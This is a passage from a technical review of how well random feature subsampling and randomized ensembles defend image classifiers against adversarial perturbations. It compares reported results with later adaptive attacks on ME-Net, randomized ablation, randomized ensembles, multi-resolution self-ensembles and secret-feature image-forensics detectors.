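Nearly every mask includes some altered values, so the sparse results cannot be explained by masks that miss the altered pixels. At a drop rate of 90%, a mask misses every altered value only 4% of the time if the attacker alters one colour value in each of 31 pixels, and about one time in 18,000 if the attacker alters all three. On average, though, only three to nine of the roughly 300 values in a mask are altered. The network evidently tolerates a few wrong values, which the worst-case proofs do not assume.

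### Whether random pixels are robust features

Hosseini and colleagues also offer an explanation that does not depend on uncertainty about the mask. It builds on Tsipras and colleagues' argument that adversarial training makes a network ignore weakly informative features and rely on a few strongly informative ones, called robust features. Neighbouring pixels are largely redundant, so each adds little information to the others. Randomly dropping pixels leaves ones that are further apart, and each of these adds more. Subsampling would then select robust features without adversarial training.

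It is doubtful that informative pixels are therefore robust. An attacker can shift an isolated pixel by 8/255 as easily as one in a cluster. Similar neighbouring pixels can even protect a network under L0 and L2 limits, because the attacker must alter many of them to change their average, and dropping the neighbours removes this protection.

Hosseini and colleagues draw supporting evidence from the network's first layer, where small filters combine each pixel with its neighbours. After training at a 90% drop rate, the filters had large weights only at the centre, and networks adversarially trained on MNIST have similar filters. But as they themselves explain, neighbours that are usually missing are of little use in a filter. At a 90% drop rate, on average fewer than one of the eight neighbours in a three-by-three filter is present, so the filters would look like this whether or not the network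 resisted attacks.

Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They trained a network to label subsampled images correctly, but to give every label the same probability if each retained value had been randomly raised or lowered by 16/255, their L∞ limit for CIFAR-10. The network still labelled 80.9% of unaltered subsampled images correctly, almost as many as a network without the extra task. They do not quantify how well it learned to recognise the noisy images. If it did learn to, then a random tenth of the pixels still contains fine detail that a faint perturbation can change, though an ordinary network might not use that detail.

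A direct test would give a network one fixed random mask and reveal the mask to the attacker. If the retained pixels were robust features, the network should resist the attack even though the mask never changes. Hosseini and colleagues did not run this test.

### Dropping pixels and reconstructing the image

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *ME-Net*, expected masking alone to fail because it destroys information about the object along with the perturbation. Their defence therefore fills in the missing pixels before classification. It treats the image as a matrix, with the three colour channels side by side, and looks for a simple matrix that agrees with the retained pixels:

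$$\min_{\hat{M}} \|\hat{M}\|_* \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{M}_{ij} \approx X_{ij} \text{ at the retained positions}$$

The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and minimising it favours matrices made from a few repeated row and column patterns. Most CIFAR-10 images are close to such matrices. Fewer than five patterns usually capture 90% of an image's energy, the sum of its squared singular values. The reconstruction should therefore keep the object's broad shape and lose the perturbation's fine structure.

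For training, Yang and colleagues made ten copies of each image, masking each copy to keep a different share of the pixels and then reconstructing it. At test time, the system draws one mask that keeps the average of those shares, reconstructs the image and classifies it.

They tested transfer attacks by training a copy of each system and attacking the copy. For white-box attacks, they had to deal with the reconstruction, which gives no usable gradient. The attack runs the real reconstruction forwards but replaces it with a simple differentiable function when computing the gradient, a technique called BPDA. The results on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, at an L∞ limit of 8/255:

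| Pixels retained in training | Clean | Transfer, 7 steps | White-box, 7 steps | White-box, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (ordinary network) | 93.4% | 7.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 80–100% | 94.9% | 91.8% | 46.2% | 23.5% |
| 60–80% | 92.1% | 84.5% | 53.0% | 35.1% |
| 40–60% | 89.2% | 74.9% | 59.8% | 41.6% |

The system with the best transfer result, 91.8%, retains nine tenths of the pixels on average. Hiding more pixels made transfer attacks more damaging, even after allowing for the lower clean accuracy. The same happened with photographs of house numbers and with Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, but the trend reversed on MNIST. The transfer results on colour images therefore give little support to the idea that hiding more pixels stops a perturbation. The ordinary network and ME-Net also faced perturbations from different copies. Testing both systems on the same perturbed images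 would show whether ME-Net resists perturbations better or merely produces weaker ones.

ME-Net's white-box accuracy rose as more pixels were hidden. With 40–60% of pixels retained, it was still 40.8% after 1,000 attack steps. But hiding more pixels also makes the system more random, and Yang and colleagues do not describe averaging the gradient over masks, so some of the rise may again reflect a weaker attack. They also designed two attacks for ME-Net, but neither was stronger than the general method, leaving accuracy at 41.5% and 64.9%. Other researchers later re-evaluated the defence with stronger attacks.

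Combining ME-Net with adversarial training raised the 1,000-step result to 52.8%, compared with 45.0% for adversarial training alone. With a wider network, the figures were 55.1% and 46.8%. Additional results from Yang and colleagues help to divide the gain among its parts. Every system in the following table had adversarial training:

| System | White-box accuracy, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 45.0% |
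| One masked copy per training image, half the pixels retained | 47.4% |
| Five copies, 40–60% retained | 49.3% |
| Ten copies, 40–60% retained | 52.8% |
| Ten copies, and a vote over ten masks at test time | 54.2% |

Masking and reconstruction with a single copy added 2.4 points, and the extra training copies added another 5.4. Much of ME-Net's advantage may therefore come from training on more varied images. The choice among three reconstruction algorithms changed the result by less than one point. Yang and colleagues did not test masking or reconstruction separately, so it is unknown how well either works without the other. Hosseini and colleagues' clean accuracies show that networks trained directly on masked images do better than Yang and colleagues expected.

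### One random mask compared with a vote

When ME-Net uses a single random mask at test time, it is not an ensemble, and its answer can change if someone submits the same image again. If a perturbed image causes an error with 10% of masks, an attacker who submits it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. A vote over ten masks would fail on fewer than 1% of submissions, and a vote over thousands would practically never fail. Accuracy measured with one draw per image does not show this difference.

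Yang and colleagues repeated a 100-step attack up to 50 times from different random starting points, and counted an image as safe only if every attempt failed. Accuracy fell from 53.5% to 44.8% for ME-Net with adversarial training, and from 45.1% to 41.7% for adversarial training alone. ME-Net's lead shrank from 8.4 percentage points to 3.1. Repeated attempts help an attacker against any network, but against ME-Net they also provide new masks.

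Voting over ten masks added 3.9 points against a 40-step attack but only 1.4 points against a 1,000-step attack. Voting therefore helps only modestly against a perturbation that works under most masks.

### Counting the pixels it takes to defeat a vote

Levine and Feizi tested a full vote without reconstruction, adversarial training or an entropy threshold. They attacked their MNIST classifier, which retains 45 pixels per mask, with the Pointwise attack of Schott and colleagues. This black-box attack starts from a heavily altered image that the classifier gets wrong, then restores pixels one at a time as long as the classification stays wrong. The number of altered pixels remaining measures how hard the classifier is to fool.

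| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Median pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained for L∞ | 98.8% | 4 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 99.1% | 9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 10 |
| Ordinary network, black-and-white input | 98.5% | 11 |
| Schott and colleagues' model | 99.0% | 16.5 |
| The same, black-and-white input | 99.0% | 22 |
| Randomized ablation | 96.7% | 31 |

Attacks had to change the most pixels to fool the ablation model, whose clean accuracy was 2.3 points lower than that of the best earlier model. The network trained against dense attacks was the easiest to fool, requiring fewer than half as many changed pixels as the ordinary network, which shows that robustness to one kind of attack is a poor predictor of robustness to the other.

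Levine and Feizi scored their own defence strictly. They kept the attacker's best of ten attempts on each image and counted an abstention as a success for the attacker. Each query used 10,000 masks, so the attacker received stable answers. This made the test so slow that they used only 275 images. They took all the other figures in the table from Schott and colleagues.

With 31 changed pixels, about 85% of masks contain at least one, and the average mask contains 1.8, so the attack could influence most of the votes before it succeeded. This experiment cannot show whether the network tolerates altered pixels well or the Pointwise attack exploits them badly. The certified median of eight pixels means only that the true median lies between nine and 31.

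Levine and Feizi chose a black-box attack because their classifier counts discrete votes, which have no useful gradient. They mention a way to attack similar L2 defences through gradients, but thought it would change the existing L0 attack too much for a fair comparison. They therefore did not test a white-box attack that replaces each vote with the network's probabilities. They also did not test a vote among ordinary networks that receive whole images, a comparison that would separate the benefit of hiding pixels from the benefit of voting.

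### Random mixtures of pixels

In *Random Projections for Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Carbone, Sanguinetti and Bortolussi (2021) built an ensemble in which each member receives random mixtures of all the pixels instead of a selection of them. For each member, they multiplied the image by a matrix of random Gaussian numbers to get a smaller set of values, then trained a separate network to classify the result. The ensemble adds the members' probabilities to those of an ordinary network that receives the whole image. Changing a single pixel changes the input to every member, so the counting argument for sparse attacks does not apply.

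All the attacks were computed on the ordinary network alone, with a limit of 0.3. On MNIST, projected gradient descent reduced that network's accuracy from 99.1% to 0.7%, while an ensemble with 15 small projections scored 60.3% under attack and 97.5% on clean images. On CIFAR-10, an attack by Carlini and Wagner reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 76.5% to 0%. An ensemble with 12 projections scored 58.8% under the same attack, but only 63.0% on clean images.

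The attack thus targeted one of the ensemble's 16 members on MNIST and one of 13 on CIFAR-10. Adding projections reduces that member's influence, which may explain why accuracy under projected gradient descent rose from 53.7% with six projections to 60.3% with 15. On CIFAR-10, adding projections also lowered clean accuracy, because the weaker members outvoted the network that sees the whole image more often.

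Strauss and colleagues found that ensembles of networks that all receive whole images also resist attacks on one member. Carbone and colleagues did not include such an ensemble, so their results do not isolate the effect of the projections. They also did not attack the ensemble as a whole. An attacker who knows the matrices could do so easily, since a projection is linear and has an exact gradient.

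### Larger images and transformers

Hosseini and colleagues expected larger images to tolerate higher drop rates and left ImageNet to future work. Yang and colleagues lacked the computing power for ImageNet and used Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. Under a 1,000-step attack, ME-Net with adversarial training reached 28.5% accuracy, compared with 22.1% for adversarial training alone.

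Vision transformers suit random subsampling well because they divide an image into square patches and can skip any of them. *CODI* (2026) reports ImageNet tests in which random masks hide patches from such networks, but these tests involve no attacker. Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *STRAP-ViT*, defend ImageNet transformers against adversarial stickers and report accuracy within two to three points of the clean level. However, their method selects the patches it transforms by their unusual statistics rather than at random.

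Randomising the input has not been enough to make at least one other defence at this scale robust. BaRT applies random transformations to each image, and *DRIFT* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks reduced BaRT's accuracy to below 10% on both a convolutional network and a transformer.

*Jamming Identification with Differential Transformer for Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) comes closer to the original idea, though it uses small images of radio signals. Each image is 40 by 40 pixels, divided into 100 patches, and the task is to identify which of eight kinds of jamming it shows. Several branches of one transformer receive different random patches, and the system adds up their predictions. Under a one-step attack with an L∞ limit of 8/255, its accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 44.7% for the best of three earlier defences. Both had a clean accuracy of about 80%. The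 system also adds random noise inside the network, and the comparison includes no version with only the masks or only the noise. The paper does not describe an attack with many steps or with gradients averaged over masks.

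## Results under attacks designed for the defence

The first attack experiments averaged the gradient over ten masks at most, and some did not average it. When other researchers attacked ME-Net again and averaged over 40 masks, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 35% to 15%. Most ensembles whose members receive whole images have done no better against L∞ attacks designed for them. None of the studies discussed so far includes such an attack on a plain vote over pixel subsets, so the evidence against that design under an L∞ limit comes from closely related defences.

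### Why restarts do not make up for random masks

A simple model shows how a random mask can weaken an attack without making the system safer. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value always has the same size, but points in the harmful direction under 60% of masks and in the opposite direction under the other 40%. At each step, an L∞ attack moves the value by a quarter of the maximum permitted change, and the total change cannot exceed that maximum.

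An attacker who bases each step on one new mask moves the value in the wrong direction 40% of the time. The value therefore moves back and forth, and its long-run average is 56% of the permitted change in the harmful direction. If the attacker uses the average over 41 masks for each step, the value moves in the wrong direction only about 10% of the time, and the long-run average rises to 97%.

Restarting the one-mask attack only produces another perturbation of the same quality. If the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change independently, the best of 50 restarts averages about 58%. Shorter steps help more because errors cancel over time. In this model, the one-mask attack reaches 90% with steps a fifth as long. In a real network, the gradient also changes as the image moves, so the attacker may need many more steps.

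In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that mixup inference, a defence similar in structure to randomized ablation, had been tested with too weak an attack. Mixup inference blends the image with each of 15 other images and averages one network's scores over the 15 blends. Its developers reported about 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255, compared with 42.5% for the same network without blending. The developers' adaptive attack computed several perturbations separately and then averaged them. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the whole blending and averaging procedure at each of 50 steps. This attack lowered accuracy to 43.9%, reducing the gain from blending from about 14 points to 1.4.

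### ME-Net under gradient averaging

ME-Net hides random pixels, reconstructs the image and classifies the result. Tramèr and colleagues chose to attack it because similar random defences had already failed, but Yang and colleagues had tested ME-Net fairly thoroughly and found it robust.

Tramèr and colleagues mainly criticised the original attack for using restarts without averaging over masks within each step. The original tests also included attacks that need no gradient, but these work poorly when the same query can return different answers. Yang and colleagues had designed two attacks for ME-Net. One computed a perturbation for the reconstructed image and added it to the original image, and the other restricted the gradient to broad patterns in the image. Neither beat the general attack, and Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that the two attacks were poorly suited to the defence.

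For the re-evaluation, Yang and colleagues supplied two trained models that use a faster reconstruction method, called universal singular value thresholding. The results on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255:

| ME-Net model | One mask per step, 200 steps | Average over 40 masks per step |
|---|---|---|
| Without adversarial training | 35% | 15% |
| With adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

The first column matches the results in the original paper, so the drop comes from the better attack and not from a weaker reimplementation of the defence. The accuracy of a model with the nuclear-norm reconstruction, also without adversarial training, fell to 13% under the same attack.

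The second row is worse for ME-Net. The same type of network has over 40% robust accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made it less robust. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the attack used during training was too weak because it followed one mask at a time, so the network never learned to resist perturbations that work across masks. A developer who combines feature subsampling with adversarial training could make the same mistake.

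On CIFAR-10, the faster reconstruction method reconstructed very little, so its output was roughly the masked image. The 15% figure from the re-evaluation is therefore close to a test of pixel masking by itself, though with a single mask per image and no vote.

When Tramèr and colleagues removed the masking and reconstruction and attacked the trained network directly, they could not push its accuracy below 10%. An ordinary network's accuracy falls to zero at the same perturbation limit. Training on masked images therefore seems to have made the network slightly more robust, which gives some support to Hosseini and colleagues' idea that such training favours robust features. Masking the image at test time added at most another five percentage points. Part of this gain may reflect remaining weakness in the attack, since the random masks made the model's predictions vary even on the same input.

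Voting over many masks could raise or lower the 15%. If a perturbed image causes an error under 60% of masks, a single mask gives the right answer 40% of the time, but a large vote is almost always wrong. If the perturbation works under only 40% of masks, the vote is almost always right, provided wrong answers don't outnumber right ones. An attack that averages over masks targets the quantity that decides the vote, so there is little reason to expect voting to restore most of the lost accuracy.

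### Ensembles that vote

Before these tests, He, Wei and colleagues had examined in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) whether several weak defences combine to make a strong one. One of their cases was feature squeezing, which classifies the original image, a version with fewer colour levels and a smoothed version, then rejects the image if the predictions differ too much.

On CIFAR-10, fooling an undefended network took an average L2 perturbation of 0.214. Fooling it took 0.945 with colour levels reduced and 0.205 with the image smoothed. A network with both defences was not much harder to fool than one with colour reduction alone. He et al. found similar results for a group of specialised networks and for three separate detectors of adversarial images. They suggest that combinations fail because one perturbation often works against several defences.

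Feature subsampling also gives different predictors different versions of an image. If the predictors have no pixels in common, an L∞ attacker can perturb each predictor's input separately at full strength, so the attack can succeed even if the predictors share no weakness.

Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated three ensembles of several networks, all of which had appeared at leading conferences. Every member receives the whole image. The CIFAR-10 results:

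| Ensemble | Reported robust accuracy | After re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained to give diverse predictions | 48.4% (L∞ 0.01) | 0% (L∞ 0.01) |
| Networks that each learn one digit of a binary code for the label | 57% (L∞ 0.031) | under 5% (L∞ 0.031) |
| Three networks with different numerical precision | 13.5% (L∞ 0.1) | 1.5% (L∞ 0.031) |

The diverse ensemble had looked robust mainly because the original attack stopped after ten short steps. Tripling the step length cut accuracy to 26%, and using 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a second attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original, reduced it to zero. In the code ensemble, the formula that combined the networks' outputs was numerically unstable, which made the gradient unreliable. Both problems could arise in any ensemble, regardless of which features its members receive.

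The mixed-precision ensemble matters more here because, like randomized ablation, it takes a majority vote, which has no useful gradient. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent on the average. Two networks can win the vote for one class while the average favours another, but the attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%. The same substitution would work for any vote over feature subsets whose members output probabilities.

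Some evidence on ensembles is positive. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) redesigned the code-based ensemble and found it more robust to adaptive attacks than an ordinary ensemble of convolutional networks. A form of adversarial training designed for such ensembles made it more robust still.

### Ensembles that pick a member at random

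Some systems choose one member at random for each query instead of combining all of them. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that gradient averaging can fail against these systems even when the attacker computes the average exactly. Suppose one perturbation fools only the first of two networks and another fools only the second. If the system picks each network equally often, either perturbation would succeed half the time. The average gradient can instead lead the attacker to a perturbation between the two that fools neither network.

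Their own attack goes through the members one at a time. It looks for a change that fools the current member and keeps the change only if the expected accuracy of the whole system does not rise. They tested it on pairs of networks in which the first was adversarially trained and the second learned from the first one's adversarial examples. The results for small ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, at an L∞ limit of 8/255:

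| System and attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random pair, averaged gradient | 61.1% |
| Random pair, averaged gradient, ten random restarts | 63.0% |
| Random pair, member by member | 40.7% |
| Adversarially trained network alone | 45.7% |

Restarts made the attack slightly less effective because they extend the search for a perturbation with a high average loss, which need not fool any member. The pair had seemed 15 points more robust than the single network but was actually five points less robust. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, the pair's robustness fell from an apparent 35.9% to 19.5%, below the single network's 24.3%.

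Another of their tests used three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Each correctly classified about 87% of images perturbed to fool one of the others, but failed completely on images perturbed to fool itself. When the system picked one of the three at random, its accuracy was 43.4% under the averaged-gradient attack and 14.9% under the member-by-member attack. A lack of transfer between members is therefore poor evidence of robustness. This result is directly relevant to the design of Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues, which picks a few feature-subset members for each query.

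In a later paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when a random choice between two networks can help. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the networks' error rates under attack. The random choice is more robust than the better network if and only if

$$\Pr(\text{each can be fooled, but not both by one perturbation}) > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$$

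where the probability is over images. If the condition holds, the best rule is to pick each network half the time.

When two networks use disjoint sets of pixels, an L∞ attacker who can fool each one separately can also fool both at once, by copying each perturbation onto the pixels that its target uses. The combined perturbation stays within the L∞ limit. The probability on the left in the theorem is therefore zero, and choosing a network at random can never beat using the better one. Under an L2 or L0 limit, the combined perturbation may be too large, so a random choice can still help. The theorem applies to picking one member at random, not to voting.

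Choosing a member at random brought modest gains when every member was already robust. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 under the stronger, member-by-member attack. They measured an accuracy of 42.0% for one adversarially trained network, 45.8% for a random choice among five trained independently, and 47.4% for a random choice among five trained with their own method.

### The multi-resolution ensemble

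A more recent dispute concerns the ensemble in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). It feeds a single network four versions of the image at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side, each with random noise and small shifts. The ensemble members are classifiers attached to different layers of this network, so each works from all four resolutions rather than from a random subset of pixels.

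The system combines its members with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax rescales their scores so that no single member or label can dominate, then returns one of the higher scores for each label, but not the highest. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, against AutoAttack at an L∞ limit of 8/255. They used no adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 result would have ranked among the top three models at the time. The researchers also found that attacks on the system produced changes that people could recognise, such as features of the target class. Earlier work had associated such changes with robust networks.

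Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the system from the published code, because the models behind the highest figures were not available. AutoAttack gave them 61.8% on CIFAR-10. They then strengthened the attack in stages, using 100 test images:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
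| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy that averages the members | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With gradient averaging | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more averaging and other refinements | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result of two attack methods | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop in accuracy came from computing the perturbation with a plain average in place of CrossMax, then applying it to the real system. CrossMax had hidden gradients useful to an attacker without removing the weakness. Using more random draws per step also strengthened the attack, up to about 100 draws, with no consistent improvement beyond that. Each figure has a margin of error of several points because the test used only 100 images, but that is small compared with a fall of 51 points.

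*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the first version of this re-evaluation, which reported accuracy near zero, had an error in its code. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. The perturbation had reached about 16/255 after two rounds, and 20 rounds allowed up to 160/255. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the error, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version. To prevent a repeat, Zhang and colleagues saved the perturbed images and used a separate program to check them against the original images and the real defence.

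Fort also reported a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model that uses all 54 layers. This is consistent with the corrected 13.6%, since both the model and the attack were different. It is still less than half of the original 48% unless the exact figure is 24% or higher.

Another objection in the note is that some successful attacks change what people see. When Fort showed a lecture audience two perturbed images and a short list of classes, they chose the same wrong labels as the model, calling a house a road and a sea a mountain. This is weak evidence because the audience saw only two images and had few labels to choose from, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations were recognisable. The corrected re-evaluation leaves little doubt that AutoAttack had greatly overstated the system's robustness.

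### The missing L∞ test of pixel-subset ensembles

None of these evaluations uses a strong adaptive L∞ attack on a pure pixel-subset ensemble. Hosseini and colleagues' dense attacks and the ME-Net re-evaluation both targeted systems that use one mask at a time. Levine and Feizi tested a voting ensemble, but only with a sparse black-box attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd relied on proofs about sparse changes.

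The test would be easy to run on networks that use disjoint sets of pixels. An L∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so a tester can attack each network on its own pixels with the full limit, and the separate perturbations always combine into one permitted image. The tester has no random mask to average over. For each wrong label, the tester counts how many networks can be made to vote for it and how many of the others can at least be made to stop voting for the right label.

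A vote over fresh random masks takes more work to attack. At a drop rate of 90%, 35% of pixel values are hidden by all of the masks in a step if the attack uses ten masks per step, 1.5% if it uses 40, and almost none if it uses 100. A good test would follow the gradient of the averaged probabilities instead of the votes, raise the number of masks and steps until accuracy stopped falling, and then check the perturbed images on a full vote with new masks.

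Without such a test, low robustness under L∞ attacks is still an inference, but it is well supported. Every member receives altered pixels, attacks that average over masks succeed against ME-Net, and attacks that average probabilities succeed against a vote. The 10% accuracy of ME-Net's bare network is a reason to expect accuracy above zero.

Any result for feature subsampling under attacks designed for it would have to match the results of adversarial training. The top-ranked CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, is a 2024 entry with 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy at an L∞ limit of 8/255. It is a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Another entry had 75.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but 73.1% under an adaptive attack. A much smaller ResNet-18, listed as using no extra data, had 85.7% clean and 52.5% robust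 accuracy. An ordinary network on the same list had 94.8% clean and 0% robust accuracy.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy somewhat, and *VanillaBench* confirms that this happens even when the ordinary and robust networks have the same architecture. Feature subsampling lowers it more. The 110-layer network of Hosseini and colleagues reached at most 83.0% clean accuracy when given a tenth of the pixels, less than the ResNet-18 above. Subsampling also has no reliable robust accuracy under L∞ attacks to make up for this loss.

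### Stronger sparse attacks

For sparse perturbations, however, a single attack is about as strong as the usual test, *Sparse-AutoAttack*, or stronger, on 17 of 18 main settings. *Sparse-AutoAttack* combines two gradient methods with a random search over pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces the single attack, which uses the gradient to pick candidate pixel swaps and keeps a swap only if it moves the network's loss in the attacker's favour.

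The tests cover 12 CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks. None of them subsamples features; the paper mentions randomized ablation only as a certified defence. The results are still useful because they give a current upper limit for the alternatives. The table counts a CIFAR-10 image as lost if either the new attack or sparse-AutoAttack succeeds:

| Network | Changed pixels | Robust accuracy |
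|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 5.0% |
| Ordinary | 10 | 0.1% |
| Five networks, adversarially trained for L∞ | 20 | 2.6–7.4% |
| Four networks, adversarially trained for L2 | 20 | 3.9–11.1% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained for sparse attacks | 20 | 31.9% and 56.3% |

Hammoudeh and Lowd's ensemble of 180 networks has a certified accuracy of 41.6% for any change to up to 24 CIFAR-10 pixels. No attack on 20 pixels can reduce its accuracy below that figure, whereas known attacks already do so for ten of the 11 adversarially trained networks. The remaining network has an accuracy of 56.3% under known attacks, but a better attack might reduce it below 41.6%. In exchange for its guarantee, the ensemble has a clean accuracy of only 56% to 58%, so it suits a defender who considers sparse attacks likely.

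Relying on gradients can also make a network look more robust than it is. On the two networks trained for sparse attacks, the gradient methods in sparse-AutoAttack left 75% to 84% of images correctly classified, while random search left 35% to 61%. The new attack was weaker when it accepted every suggested swap without checking the loss, leaving 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points more CIFAR-10 images correctly classified.

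This check would be unreliable against fresh random masks, because a swap could appear to work through a lucky draw. The attacker would have to average the loss over many masks at each of the usual 10,000 steps. With 100 masks, that means a million forward passes and a million backward passes per image. An ensemble with a fixed partition has no such randomness, so the new attack could run directly on its averaged probabilities. The result would show how far the ensemble's true robustness exceeds its certificate. For randomized ablation on MNIST, the only comparable figure is the median of 31 changed pixels that Levine and Feizi measured with an older black-box attack. A gradient-guided search may need fewer.

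## When the attacker does not know which features are used

A defender can also draw one random subset of features and keep it fixed and secret. The attacker has to develop the attack on a different model, usually one that uses all the features, and hope that it transfers. In image forensics, where researchers have tested this idea most directly, a secret subset stopped between 41% and 71% of attacks that had always worked before. In some later tests, though, retraining part of the model did just as well.

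### The secret subset as a key

*Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (Chen, Tondi and colleagues, 2018) studies detectors that decide whether someone has processed a photograph. The attacker wants a processed image to pass as an original. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the type of detector, the training images and the full list of features, but not which k features the detector uses. It also assumes that the attacker cannot submit images to the detector and see its answers.

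These features are 686 statistics about the differences between neighbouring pixels, and changing one pixel can alter many of them. There is also only one detector, so there is no vote. The counting argument for protection against changes to a few pixels therefore does not apply, and any benefit has to come from the attacker not knowing which features are used or from the smaller number of features.

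An attacker doesn't need to know which 20 of the 686 statistics are used, because a perturbation that works on most subsets will probably work on the secret one. There are about 1.7 × 10³⁸ possible subsets, which makes guessing the right one infeasible but doesn't prevent this attack. The secret subset therefore differs from a decryption key, which must be exactly right to be useful.

### Why an attack on all the features can miss

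Chen and colleagues analyse a simple model in which the features follow a normal distribution, with opposite means for processed and original images. The attacker moves a processed image straight towards the full detector's decision boundary. A strength of α = 1 takes it exactly to the boundary, and α = 1.2 takes it 20% further. If the features are independent and equally variable, the probabilities of missing a processed image are

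$$P_{\text{clean}} = \Phi\left(-z\sqrt{\eta}\right), \qquad P_{\text{attack}} = \Phi\left(\frac{z(\alpha-1)}{\sqrt{1/\eta+\alpha^2-2\alpha}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, z measures how well the full detector separates the two classes, and η is the share of features in use, provided all are equally informative. With z = 4, the value in their simulations, the formulas give:

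| Features used | Missed, no attack | Missed, α = 1.2 | Missed, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.003% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Half | 0.2% | 78% | 99.8% |
| A tenth | 10% | 60% | 90% |

Hiding which features are used gives weak protection because, when the features are independent, the part of the perturbation that falls on the secret subset still points in the most harmful direction. An attack that reaches the boundary always succeeds at least half the time, and a stronger attack recovers most of what the attacker lost by not knowing the subset.

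Correlated features can change that direction. Suppose processing raises two equally variable statistics, the first by twice as much as the second, and their random variation has a correlation of 0.8. The best detector scores an image as twice the first statistic minus the second, because the subtraction cancels some of the shared variation. To fool it, an attacker lowers the first statistic and raises the second. A detector that uses only the second statistic then becomes more confident that the image is processed.

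In simulations with 300 correlated features, Chen and colleagues found that the attack's direction was often far from the most harmful direction for the subset in use. The mismatch was largest when the features had similar variances. In that case, when the subset was small, the two directions were almost at right angles, and making the attack stronger hardly increased its effect.

### Measured security and accuracy

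Chen and colleagues trained support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, to recognise contrast enhancement and median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. They used 1,400 photographs for training and 600 for testing. Detectors that used all 686 statistics made no errors on the test images, but attacks on them always succeeded.

They then tested detectors that used random subsets of the statistics on the same attacked images, averaging the results over 100 subsets of each size. Detectors using 20 statistics missed 36% to 55% of attacked contrast-enhanced images and 29% to 59% of attacked median-filtered ones, depending on the attack's strength. Without an attack, they missed 1.3% and 0% respectively, and false alarms stayed close to zero. Using random subsets therefore reduced accuracy very little, far less than removing most of the pixels does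 for a classifier of photographs.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the attacker's success rate falls below 40%, but this holds only for the weakest attack. That attack stopped as soon as the full detector rated the image as equally likely to be processed or unprocessed, while the strongest continued until the detector's estimated probability of processing fell to 10%. Even the strongest attack typically changed a pixel by only about 0.5 to 0.6 grey levels out of 255, so an attacker could have gone much further without visibly altering the image. Each image took about two hours to attack, which limited the tests.

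Dividing each statistic by its standard deviation made the detectors considerably more secure, as the theory predicts. In one test, the attacker could alter the statistics directly, which is easier than finding pixel changes that produce the desired statistics. The detector missed far fewer contrast-enhanced images once it used fewer than about 600 of the 686 statistics against the weakest attack, or about 400 against the strongest.

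An attacker who knows about the defence can train many detectors on random subsets of the features and attack their average prediction, just as an attacker can average gradients over random masks. Chen and colleagues tried this with 50 and 100 detectors, and the attack worked better with 100. It was then about as effective as the attack on the full detector for contrast enhancement, but less effective for median filtering.

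They take this result as further support for the defence, but the attack may not have reached its full strength. With subsets of 20 statistics, about 23% of the statistics appear in none of 50 random subsets, and 5% appear in none of 100. The test also left out the standardised statistics, where the attack on the full detector points in the worst direction and averaging might help the attacker most.

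### Deep features and the retraining control

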